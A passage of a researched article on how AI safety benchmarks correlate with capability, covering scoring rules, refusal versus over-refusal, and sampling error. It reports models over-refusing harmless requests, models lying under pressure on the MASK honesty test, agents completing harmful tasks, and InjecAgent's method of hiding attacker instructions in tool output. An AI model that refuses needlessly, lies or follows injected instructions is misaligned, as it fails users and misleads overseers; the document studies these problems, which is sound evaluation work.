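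Capability benchmarks, however, did badly on the discriminant test. With summarization excluded, pairs of benchmarks with different capability labels agreed as closely as pairs with the same label. The difference between the averages was zero to two decimal places. Though "reasoning" and "knowledge" may differ in principle, these benchmarks do not distinguish them, as one would expect if a general factor accounts for most of the variation.

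Desai and colleagues report that benchmarks labelled ethics, privacy, bias and unsafe behaviour correlate more strongly, ignoring sign, with capability benchmarks than with one another. The privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks correlated strongly and negatively with capability. The unsafe-behaviour group contains WMDP, a sycophancy test and a set of questions about risks from advanced AI, and all three also correlated negatively with capability in Ren and colleagues' chat panel.

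This effect is small. For the four labels, the average strength of correlation with capability benchmarks was only 0.04 higher than with benchmarks for other safety concepts. Desai and colleagues counted any difference above zero as confirmation, which is a lenient test. Safety benchmarks also agree so weakly with one another that even a weak correlation with capability can exceed that agreement. For example, Ren and colleagues found low capability correlations for their three main bias benchmarks, which is compatible with the later finding if bias benchmarks correlate even less with one another. Some individual cases are clearer, such as BBQ accuracy, a widely used bias score that ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do.

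Weak agreement does not show that the benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues compare them to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. The score adds up five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone. A baby can have a problem with one sign and not the others, and the total is still useful. Safety may be similar, since a model that protects private data won't necessarily be good at spotting toxic comments.

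Agent-safety benchmarks also tend not to agree with one another. The median correlation between the benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' audit was 0.22. Among their 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm but was the worst at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless on R-Judge. Wang and colleagues had not expected the benchmarks to agree, but they object to using one as a substitute for the others.

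### Refusal and over-refusal

Refusal benchmarks reward a model for turning down harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Researchers responded to this weakness with over-refusal benchmarks, which reward a model for answering harmless requests that look suspicious.

Desai and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.42 between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. So part of a refusal score reflects how cautious a model is in general, and a developer can raise the score by making the model more reluctant to answer anything. Capability explains this pattern poorly. Desai and colleagues also found that the average correlation of OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, with other over-refusal benchmarks was 0.52 to 0.62 stronger than with reasoning, knowledge or comprehension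 benchmarks.

A benchmark can therefore be fairly independent of capability and still be misleading. A reader needs both scores to learn whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### The pattern in individual answers

Two benchmarks can produce similar rankings even if models find different questions hard. Desai and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with answers to individual questions, for the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer simply as right or wrong. They used a standard model from educational testing:

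$$P(\text{model } m \text{ gets item } i \text{ right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-b_i)}}$$

Here θ is the model's level on some hidden trait and b is the item's difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted the same S-shaped curve to whole benchmarks, but with a separate slope for each benchmark. "Right" on a safety benchmark means the safe response.

For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted the equation twice, once with a single θ per model and once with a separate θ per model for each benchmark. They hid 20% of the answers during fitting and checked how well each version predicted them. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that the equation gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. If two benchmarks measure the same trait, a second θ should barely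 raise the AUC.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Ethics and a capability | 0.012 |
| Unsafe behaviour (reversed) and a capability | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

By this measure, an ethics benchmark and a capability benchmark share a trait as fully as two capability benchmarks do, and more fully than two safety benchmarks with the same label do. This supports the results from the rankings, and it is harder to dismiss as a coincidence of averages because it uses thousands of separate answers. But those answers come from only 53 models, and the published uncertainty ranges account only for the choice of items. They would be wider if they also accounted for the choice of models.

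The 0.062 for refusal and over-refusal is hard to interpret because the equation assumes that a higher θ makes success more likely on both benchmarks. It cannot fit a single trait that helps on one and hurts on the other. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour to deal with this, but they do not mention doing so for over-refusal. If they did not, much of the 0.062 could come from one such trait, caution.

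The same models tend to do well on CALM, a bias benchmark, and EntityMatching, which tests whether models can tell if two database records describe the same thing. The two have a correlation of 0.57. But success on one is a poor guide to which answers a model gets right on the other. Using separate traits for the two benchmarks improves the AUC by 0.063, about as much as for refusal and over-refusal. A capability correlation alone can therefore miss differences in individual answers.

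### What a high correlation implies

When a safety benchmark correlates highly with capability, Ren and colleagues suspect researchers of the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of assuming that two things are different because they have different names. If TruthfulQA mostly measures accuracy, for example, it is open to safetywashing, which means presenting capability gains as safety progress.

The second conclusion is that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that greater capability leaves unchanged or makes worse, such as sycophancy and jailbreaks. If a safety property improves whenever models become more capable, developers will improve it anyway through their ordinary work. This is the "bitter lesson" in the title of the forum post, a reference to Rich Sutton's argument that AI methods that use growing computing power overtake those designed for a fixed amount.

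The advice to leave some problems to ordinary progress is safe only if the benchmark captures the problem, an assumption that the point about measurement undermines. If TruthfulQA measures accuracy and misses deliberate deception, scores will keep rising as models improve, but this gives no reason to think that deception is going away. A researcher who moved on would have abandoned an unsolved problem. Ren and colleagues state the assumption in a parenthesis, and adamk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a highly correlated benchmark may fail to capture the property it is meant to measure. A high correlation is therefore a good reason to look for a better benchmark, but a much weaker reason to stop working on the problem.

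Some researchers would keep the benchmark but use it to compare one model's scores before and after applying a safety technique, so that differences in capability between models don't affect the comparison. Ren and colleagues accept this logic but doubt that the field will stick to the rule. They cite research on recognizing blurred or noisy images, where an early paper proposed metrics that controlled for capability and later work drifted away from them. They would prefer benchmarks designed so that capability doesn't affect the scores.

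A commenter on the post, shash42, objected that the correlations reflect how AI has developed so far and may be weak evidence about the benchmarks themselves, since release date could drive both scores. He also predicted that WMDP's correlation would turn positive if developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models. He pointed out that anyone could lower a benchmark's capability correlation by adding models with extra safety training to the panel.

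In reply, adamk largely agreed. He wrote that the correlations depend on the models and the capability tests, that they do not show a causal or intrinsic connection, and that they might not persist in more capable models. He defended them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will remain as models scale further. The post notes that TruthfulQA seemed less closely tied to scale among weaker models, and predicts that sycophancy will also become more closely tied to scale as models become more capable.

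Two years later, the prediction about WMDP had not come true in Desai and colleagues' panel, where the unsafe-behaviour group still had a strongly negative correlation with capability. But there were signs of the mechanism in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions. Each refusal counted as a wrong answer, which raises the safety score. If enough leading models did the same, the correlation would weaken and could change sign, even with no change to the benchmark.

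Another reply is that safety should rise with scale. *The Sweet Lesson* argues that good solutions to AI safety should work better with more computing power. One of its examples is deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about safety principles before it answers, so more computation can make the answer safer. If such methods succeed, safety scores will rise with compute, and a high correlation with capability will be a sign of success. Adamk and colleagues also describe the ideal as training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. They object to developers claiming credit for safety gains that scaling would have produced anyway.

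Competence can also be part of safety. An assistant that gives dangerous medical advice out of ignorance is unsafe, and a safety benchmark should penalise that ignorance. But competence is not enough, because a model may know moral rules and still not follow them. Ren and colleagues, in making the case for machine ethics research, cite the observation that sociopaths can have this knowledge without being inclined to act on it. ETHICS tests whether a model knows the rules. A high score is probably necessary for reliably moral behaviour, but it is weak evidence of it.

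In other cases capability makes a model less safe. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, compare GPT-5 with GPT-2. GPT-5 is more capable, but people may judge it less safe because it could help someone design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. A benchmark that detects this danger should correlate negatively with capability, and removing the effect of capability from its scores would hide the danger.

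Safety training provides more direct evidence on this dispute than correlations between models do. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that gains in capability and safety are only partially correlated. It also reports that safety training made agents much less vulnerable, and that the improvement was larger than growth in general capability would predict. Safety training should not have had this effect if agent-safety benchmarks measured only capability.

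Correlation also leaves out how much a score changes. Ren and colleagues say in a diagram that a benchmark is open to safetywashing if it has a high correlation with capability and a steep slope. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that the slope of a fitted line is

$$\text{slope} = r \times \frac{s_{\text{safety}}}{s_{\text{capability}}}$$

where r is the ordinary correlation and s is a standard deviation. Once the correlation is known and the capability score has a fixed spread, the slope only adds how widely the safety scores vary. He thought it would be clearer to report that variation directly, and adamk agreed. Imagine ten models whose safety scores run from 50% to 52% in exact order of capability. The capability correlation is 1, but a technique that raised a model's score by 20 points could hardly be scaling in disguise.

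A low correlation is also weak evidence that a safety property is independent of capability, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Noise in a benchmark's scores lowers the correlation, so a badly made test can look more independent of capability than a good one. Completely random scores would have a correlation near zero. Suppose the true correlation between a safety property and capability is 0.8, but only a quarter of the variation in a benchmark's scores reflects real differences between models. The observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √0.25 = 0.4, which is at the border of what Ren and colleagues call low.

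Even a precise score that is independent of capability may have little to do with harm, and its correlation with MMLU cannot show whether it does. In a review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which ignore how serious each failure is. They also note that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. In one of their examples, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content. After adjusting for how often real users make each kind of request, they estimated that the rate of unrefused requests was about six times higher for hateful content than for self-harm.

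Wang and colleagues hold that a benchmark's validity depends on how someone wants to use the score. For example, a person choosing an assistant that won't repeat common myths can use its TruthfulQA score even if that score closely follows capability, because a model that avoids myths through general knowledge still avoids them. But a company that cites the same score as evidence that its safety research works has to show that the score rose more than it would have from scaling alone.

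## How a scoring rule lets capability into a safety score

The same answers from the same models can produce safety scores that correlate strongly with capability under one scoring rule and hardly at all under another. Researchers make many scoring decisions before testing any model, such as which formula turns the answers into a number and whether a failed attempt at a crime counts as harm. These decisions can make a safety score partly a measure of capability, sometimes with more capable models scoring as less safe.

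### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

Some of the best evidence comes from the agent-safety audit that Wang and colleagues published in July 2026. They ran each benchmark once per model, with its official code and scorer. Three of the benchmarks had results for most of the 22 models:

- R-Judge, the test of judging agents' records, contains 571 of them. Its creators labelled 301 unsafe and 270 harmless.
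- InjecAgent hides an attacker's instruction in the text that one of the agent's tools returns. The audit used 300 cases.
- AgentHarm consists of openly harmful requests, such as ordering a fake passport. The audit used 44 tasks.

The fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, had results for only five models.

### Four metrics on the same records

R-Judge produces a list of verdicts for each model, which can be scored in several ways. Recall is the share of unsafe records that the model calls unsafe. Specificity is the share of harmless records that it calls harmless. Precision is the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. F1, the benchmark's headline metric, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low.

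Wang and colleagues calculated how four of these metrics correlate with the two capability tests across 20 models.

| R-Judge metric | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.16 | 0.07 |

R-Judge appears to largely track capability when scored by F1, but hardly at all when scored by specificity. This contrast does not depend on any single developer. When Wang and colleagues left out one developer at a time, the correlation with MMLU stayed between 0.72 and 0.82 for F1 and between 0.04 and 0.32 for specificity.

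They attribute the contrast to the definitions, since F1 and balanced accuracy include recall, while specificity measures performance only on harmless records. That can't fully explain it, because recall alone has a correlation of only 0.40 with capability. The rest probably comes from differences in caution. A model that is quick to label records unsafe gains recall and loses specificity, however well it reads them, so both figures partly reflect caution. Balanced accuracy averages the two, which cancels much of this effect and leaves mostly the ability to tell unsafe records from harmless ones, which tends to be better in more capable models.

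Balanced accuracy is more informative than specificity for someone who wants to know whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour, even though specificity has a low correlation with capability. A model that called every record harmless would have a perfect specificity of 1 but would be useless as a monitor. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing. The high correlation between balanced accuracy and capability may simply mean that recognising danger takes skill.

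F1 has the opposite weakness. A model that answers "unsafe" every time catches all the unsafe records, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals the share of records that really are unsafe, which is 301/571, or 0.527. With P for precision and R for recall,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} \approx 0.690$$

Always answering "unsafe" gets a higher F1 than five of the 21 models with usable results. Those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57, even though they all distinguish unsafe records from harmless ones to some degree, which a constant answer cannot do. The F1 for always answering "unsafe" also depends on the mix of records, and would be 0.95 if 90% of them were unsafe.

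Two real models are practically tied on F1, the headline metric, even though only one of them is a fairly discerning judge. OpenAI's o3-mini had an F1 of 0.702 and the highest specificity in the panel, 0.97. Llama 3.1 8B had a specificity of 0.04 and a balanced accuracy of 0.52, which means that it called nearly every record unsafe. Those figures imply an F1 of about 0.70.

### Calibration and the Brier score

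Some formulas combine a safety property, such as calibration, with accuracy in a single number. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration matters for safety because people need to know when they can rely on a model.

One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated probability and what turned out to be true. Ren and colleagues split it into two parts. Take all the answers that a model gives with confidence c, and let p be the share of them that are correct. A correct answer has a squared gap of (1 − c)² and a wrong one has c², so the average is

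$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (p-c)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term on the right is the calibration error, which is zero when confidence equals accuracy. The second, the refinement term, does not include confidence, and it shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. The full Brier score for a multiple-choice test also counts the probabilities of the options the model did not choose, but the logic is the same.

Suppose that model A is right 90% of the time but always states a confidence of 70%. Its calibration error is 0.04 and its refinement term is 0.09, which add up to a Brier score of 0.13. Model B is right 60% of the time and always states a confidence of 60%. Its calibration error is zero, but its refinement term is 0.24. Lower is better, so A gets the better Brier score even though its confidence is off by 20 points and B's is exactly right.

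The alternative is the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which averages only the first term and takes the square root. In the example, it is 0.20 for A and 0 for B. Ren and colleagues correlated both measures with accuracy on the same test, after converting them so that a higher value means better calibration.

| Models and test | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models, MMLU | 0.955 | 0.201 |
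| Base models, MMLU | 0.986 | 0.025 |
| Image-recognition models, ImageNet | 0.985 | 0.152 |

Across models, then, the Brier score measures almost the same thing as accuracy. Ren and colleagues accept it for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, where accuracy may hardly change. For comparing models, they recommend RMS calibration error, their example of a metric that controls for capability by design.

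However, once accuracy is removed from the score, a model can score perfectly without being useful. A model that guesses on every four-option question and reports 25% confidence has an RMS calibration error of zero, because its confidence matches its accuracy. Nobody would want to rely on its answers, so a reader still needs the accuracy figure next to the calibration figure.

### Two halves of a bias benchmark

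BBQ, a set of questions about nine kinds of social bias, has two parts that look alike. In the ambiguous part, the text does not contain the answer. Desai and colleagues give an example in which Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype. In the disambiguated part, the text includes the missing fact, so the model only has to read it.

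Among the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, capability had a correlation of −0.37 with scores on the ambiguous part of BBQ and 0.77 with scores on the disambiguated part. BBQ includes the disambiguated part as a comparison for the ambiguous part, and Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on it as a safety metric.

Capability can also affect scores on the ambiguous questions. As Desai and colleagues point out, a model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly, and the score does not distinguish between the two. This may help explain why BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning scores than with other bias scores (the average correlation, ignoring sign, is 0.15 higher). Since BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in a commercial model release, a buyer may learn more from it about the model's reasoning than about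 its biases.

Knowledge can also give a model a worse safety score. DecodingTrust-Fair lists a person's attributes, including race, gender, age and education, and has the model predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The score measures how much the predictions differ between groups. Incomes do differ between groups, so a model that knows this may show larger gaps and get a worse score. Desai and colleagues suggest that this is why scores on the benchmark have a strong negative correlation with scores on knowledge tests. The scoring rule counts these gaps as bias, but whether a well-informed prediction is biased depends on what fairness requires.

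### When failure counts as safety

An agent can avoid causing harm by refusing or by being too incompetent to finish. AgentHarm's main score treats these outcomes alike. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, illustrate the scoring with the fake passport task. The agent has to search the dark web, open a seller's page and send an email with the buyer's details. The scorer then checks four things:

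1. whether the agent used all three tools
2. whether it used them in the right order
3. whether it wrote to the right address
4. whether the email really requests the passport

Wang and colleagues' safety score is one minus the harm score, which is the share of checks that the agent passes, averaged over tasks. An agent that starts searching for a forger and then loses track of the task passes few or none of the checks, so it scores about as safe as one that refused at once.

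Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this rule because some jailbreaks get a model to comply but leave it so confused that its help is worthless, and a benchmark that counted only refusals would exaggerate the danger of these attacks. The rule works well for measuring how much harm an agent can do today, but less well for measuring whether it is willing to do harm. If a developer makes an agent more competent without changing its willingness, its safety score falls. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that, within a model family, more capable models that do not refuse get higher harm scores.

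Llama 3.1 8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score in the audit, 0.89, and the second-lowest published GPQA score among the 18 models. Incompetence may partly explain its high safety score, but not every weak model scores well on safety. Mistral Nemo had the lowest GPQA score and a safety score of only 0.35. Wang and colleagues also had a separate judge model measure how often each agent refused. The refusal rate correlated with the safety score at 0.69, so refusals account for much of the ranking, but failed attempts could also affect it.

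A test with a robot arm shows the effect within one model. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) gave AI agents 36 tasks that could end in harm. Some were malicious, and others were dangerous only because of the circumstances, such as wiping a power strip with a wet cloth. Human annotators labeled each run as a refusal, a failed attempt or completed harm. GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 72% of runs at low reasoning effort, 75% at medium and 94% at high.

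The model refused nothing at any effort setting. If Sun and Zhang had reported only one minus the harm rate, as on AgentHarm, its safety score would have been 28% at low effort and 6% at high effort. The whole difference would have come from failed attempts. The results at low and medium effort differ by a single task, but the change from medium to high is much larger. Differences between developers cannot explain it, because the model is the same throughout.

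Using harder tasks may have a similar effect to testing weaker models. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) describes a "Complexity Paradox", in which agents sometimes fail safely because they cannot plan well enough to complete complicated harmful tasks. A benchmark with harder tasks could therefore make the same agents look safer.

Other scoring rules have the opposite effect. *LiveClawBench* (2026) uses a safety reward that gives agents credit for finishing the user's task and deducts points for unsafe behaviour, so competence raises the score. The most capable model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, still scored only 51.3 out of 100, below GLM-5.1's 59.5, although the comparison is based on 12 cases.

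An automatic judge can also label an incompetent answer harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues described models that gave meaningless one-letter answers after training on tests that require one-letter or one-word answers. The judge rated more responses harmful as the text from one of these models, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, became less coherent. A meaningless letter counts as safe on AgentHarm because it completes no part of the task, but a judge that was not trained on such responses may label it unsafe.

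Reporting the outcomes separately solves this problem. AgentHarm makes this possible because it records refusals and includes a harmless version of each task. For the passport task, the harmless version is to email a consulate about a lost passport. An agent that completes most of the harmless tasks but few of the harmful ones is probably unwilling to do harm, while one that completes few of either may just be incompetent. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) also measures task completion and safety separately, and reports that in one setup Claude Opus 4.6 completed more tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro but did notably worse on safety.

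### Answers that the scorer cannot use

Some outputs on InjecAgent are too badly formed to be scored as a successful or failed attack. Wang and colleagues excluded these from the safety score. The share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% and had a correlation of 0.55 with capability, so weaker models tended to have more of their outputs excluded.

To see how much this could matter, Wang and colleagues recalculated every score twice, once with all invalid outputs counted as safe and once with all counted as successful attacks. The table shows the safety scores, in percent, for four of the 22 models.

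| Model | Valid outputs out of 300 | Invalid outputs left out | Counted as safe | Counted as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 300 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 297 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 70.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 194 | 59.8 | 74.0 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 116 | 31.9 | 73.7 | 12.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B is far behind Gemini 2.5 Flash under two of the scoring rules and slightly ahead under the third. A model that can't follow the format gets a higher safety score if invalid outputs count as safe and a lower one if they count as attacks.

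Leaving them out means that each model's score comes from a different set of cases. The 116 cases that Llama 3.1 8B handled are unlikely to be a random sample of the 300. Wang and colleagues found that the choice to leave them out or not changed the size of InjecAgent's correlations with other measures but none of their overall conclusions. A single model's score is much less reliable than those conclusions, and it is hard to trust without knowing how many outputs it is based on.

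### The format of the questions

Scores can also agree because two benchmarks use the same question format. Desai and colleagues tested this with their reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, because each of these groups includes more than one format. The formats were multiple choice, free responses that must match a set answer, and free responses that a judge model marks. For every pair of benchmarks, they recorded whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. They then used a regression to estimate how much a shared concept and a shared format each contributed to the correlation between the model rankings.

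The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. Dividing the formats only by whether they used a judge model raised the coefficient for format to 0.526 and lowered the one for concept to about zero. A multiple-choice version of SGBench, a refusal benchmark, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like free-response refusal tests. The exact coefficients are somewhat uncertain because judge models tend to mark refusal tests and not reasoning tests, which makes format and concept hard to separate.

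Bias benchmarks show the same pattern, though a judge model is not the obvious cause here. Desai and colleagues found that different parts of one benchmark ranked models more similarly than parts of different benchmarks about the same group did. If gender bias and racial bias were separate properties, the opposite should hold, and BBQ's gender questions should rank models more like another benchmark's gender questions than like BBQ's race questions.

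This matters for capability correlations because MMLU and GPQA are multiple-choice tests. A safety benchmark in the same format may correlate with them partly because some models are better at multiple-choice tests, whatever the questions are about. Nobody has measured how much of a typical capability correlation comes from the shared format. A researcher could estimate this roughly by giving the same models the same safety questions in both formats and comparing how strongly each set of scores correlates with capability.

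### Scoring honesty separately from accuracy

MASK, a test of honesty by several of the researchers behind the 2024 comparison of safety benchmarks, is an attempt to keep capability out of a safety score. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that tests such as TruthfulQA mix up accuracy and honesty. They call a model accurate if its beliefs are true and honest if it does not contradict its beliefs, so a model that repeats a false belief it holds is inaccurate but honest.

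The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each built around a factual claim, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test has three steps:

1. A prompt written by a person gives the model a reason to make a false statement, for instance because it would suit a press release.
2. In separate conversations, neutral questions establish the model's belief. The model gets the main question three times and, for yes-or-no claims, two related questions as well. If the answers are inconsistent, it counts as having no belief.
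3. A judge model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares them. If the statement under pressure differs from the belief, the model has lied. If the belief matches the facts, the model is accurate.

The honesty score is one minus the share of examples in which the model lies. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. As another check, they asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had lied, and its answers agreed with the test's results 83.6% of the time.

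When accuracy and honesty were scored separately, they correlated with training compute in opposite directions. Across 27 models, the Spearman correlation was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples, although its beliefs were correct in 72.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6%.

The negative correlation has a weakness like AgentHarm's, because a model with no stable belief cannot lie. Of all the models listed, Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied least often (13.1% of examples) but was also explicitly honest least often (13.9%). In the remaining 73%, it either evaded the question or had no consistent belief. It therefore ranks first if the score counts lies and last if the score counts honest answers.

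Ren, Agarwal and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the analysis without the examples in which a model had no belief. The correlation with compute was weaker but still negative. It disappeared on a stricter version, in which a model had to avoid lying in ten attempts at the same prompt. A commenter on *The MASK Benchmark*, a forum post about the paper, proposed also ignoring evasions and comparing honest answers only with lies. By that measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first in the published figures, with 64% honest answers, and Llama 3.2 1B drops to about fourth, with 51%. So missing beliefs explain part of the small models' advantage, but probably not all of it.

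Later models have done much better. The top honesty score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, is 96.3%, and Scale AI's page for the benchmark already listed a top score of 96.1% in September 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3% with extended reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a strong model, scored 55.9%. Scale Labs still counts missing beliefs in a model's favour, and notes that missing beliefs and evasive answers together make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses.

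More reasoning does not affect the score consistently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 72.3% to 82.1% with extended reasoning, but o3-mini's went from 49.7% at low effort to 46.8% at high effort, a drop within the margin of error.

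## How many models a correlation needs

Wang and colleagues found two strong correlations early in their audit of agent-safety benchmarks, but both almost disappeared when they tested more models. One was between MMLU scores and specificity on R-Judge (the share of harmless records that a model calls harmless). It fell from 0.85 on the first nine models to 0.16 on 20 models.

In the other case, the correlation was between two safety scores, R-Judge specificity and the AgentHarm safety score. It was −0.64 on seven models, so the models that were best at recognising harmless behaviour seemed to be the most likely to carry out harmful tasks. On 18 models it was 0.02. The larger panel includes models that do well on both tests, such as o3-mini and Nova Lite, and one that does badly on both, Llama 3.3 70B. The trade-off does not reappear when R-Judge is scored by its other metrics.

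### Sampling error

Suppose that two scores are completely unrelated among AI models in general. A panel of seven models will still rarely give a correlation of exactly zero, because a few models will happen to line up one way or the other. This is sampling error. When there is no true relation, the standard error of ρ, which is roughly its typical distance from zero, is

$$SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

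This gives 0.41 for 7 models, 0.23 for 20 and 0.16 for 41. Halving the error takes about four times as many models.

A panel of seven models is small enough to count every outcome. The models can come in 5,040 orders, all equally likely if the two scores are unrelated. About 27% of these orders give a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, and about 14% give one at least as strong as the −0.64 behind the apparent trade-off.

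| Models in the panel | Standard error with no true relation | Chance of a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 45% |
| 7 | 0.41 | 27% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 14% |
| 18 | 0.24 | 3% |
| 20 | 0.23 | 2% |
| 41 | 0.16 | 0.1% |

The median of many correlations, such as Epoch AI's median for capability benchmarks, can be informative even if some of those correlations use only five models, but a single correlation from five models is close to worthless.

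### Intervals for the two reversals

A 95% interval gives the range of true correlations that are reasonably compatible with an estimate. It can't simply be the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, because a correlation cannot go above 1, so an estimate of 0.85 has much more room for error below it than above it. Fisher's transformation deals with this by stretching the scale near the ends:

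$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

On the new scale, the standard error is about 1/√(n−3), whatever the true correlation is. For a correlation of 0.85 across nine models, z is 1.26 and the standard error is 0.41. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range of 0.46 to 2.06, which converts back to correlations of 0.43 to 0.97.

| Correlation | Models | ρ | Approximate 95% interval |
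|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity and MMLU | 9 | 0.85 | 0.43 to 0.97 |
| R-Judge specificity and MMLU | 20 | 0.16 | −0.30 to 0.56 |
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm | 7 | −0.64 | −0.94 to 0.22 |
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm | 18 | 0.02 | −0.45 to 0.48 |

The later estimates are better but still imprecise. A correlation of 0.02 on 18 models is compatible with either a moderate trade-off between the two scores or a moderate tendency for them to rise together. These intervals are also slightly too narrow, because Fisher derived the method for ordinary correlations, not Spearman's.

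It would be wrong to compare the two intervals in each pair as if they came from separate studies. The panels are nested, meaning that the early models are also in the larger panel, so any fluke among them still affects the later estimate. Two nested estimates should therefore be closer together than two independent ones. On Fisher's scale, the standard error of the change is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1-3}-\frac{1}{n_2-3}}$$

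where n₁ is the size of the early panel and n₂ the size of the later one. For separate panels the minus sign would be a plus. The trade-off changed by 0.78 with a standard error of 0.43, which is less than two standard errors, so sampling error explains it well enough. The correlation with MMLU changed by 1.1 with a standard error of 0.33. That is more than three standard errors, and chance would rarely produce such a drop if the first nine models had been a random selection from the 20.

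The approximation is rough for nine models, but it suggests that something else contributed to the drop. The first nine models may have differed systematically from the later ones. If the early figure used the published MMLU scores that Wang and colleagues later replaced with their own measurements, that could also explain part of the drop.

All of these calculations treat the models as independent random draws from a larger population, but the models are neither independent nor randomly chosen. Wang and colleagues present their correlations as descriptions of a fixed list of 18 models, and comparisons among those 18 have no sampling error. Sampling error arises when someone applies the result to other models, such as next year's, which is usually the reason for reporting a correlation. Models from one developer also tend to resemble one another, so 20 models provide less information than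 20 independent ones would, and realistic intervals are wider than these calculations give.

### Subsets of one panel

Wang and colleagues also repeatedly drew seven of their 18 models at random and recomputed the correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm. They found that a correlation from seven models can be misleading. A quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative, although the correlation across all 18 models was 0.02.

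The quarter is close to the 27% that independent panels of seven would give if there were no true relation, but these subsets are not independent. Two random sets of seven from the same 18 share 2.7 models on average. Since the subsets contain only models that Wang and colleagues tested, their correlations also scatter around 0.02, the value for the 18, whatever the correlation may be among AI models more widely. Drawing subsets can therefore show that a seven-model result is unreliable, but not that the 18-model result is right.

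Another result from the audit passed the same kind of check. Capability correlated positively with success at ordinary customer-service tasks and negatively with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The first correlation was higher than the second in every subset of ten models that Wang and colleagues drew. But the negative correlation weakened when they later expanded the panel to about 40 models.

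### Why striking early results shrink

A researcher who tests seven models on four safety benchmarks has six pairs of benchmarks to compare. Even if the benchmarks are unrelated, each pair has a 14% chance of showing a correlation at least as strong as 0.64. If the pairs are independent, the chance that at least one reaches that level is nearly 60%. The researcher will naturally notice the strongest correlation, think of an explanation for it and test more models.

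Chance has probably exaggerated the strongest of several estimates. The same chance pattern is unlikely to recur in new models, so adding them tends to move the estimate back towards its true value, even when the relation is real.

A rough calculation shows how much shrinkage to expect. Suppose that true correlations between pairs of safety benchmarks centre on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. With seven models, the sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.41. The best guess at the true correlation is then the observed one multiplied by

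$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2+0.41^2} \approx 0.35$$

An observed correlation of −0.64 becomes about −0.22. The spread of 0.3 is a guess, but the early figure is a poor estimate under any plausible value. With 41 models, the multiplier would be 0.78.

### What small panels miss

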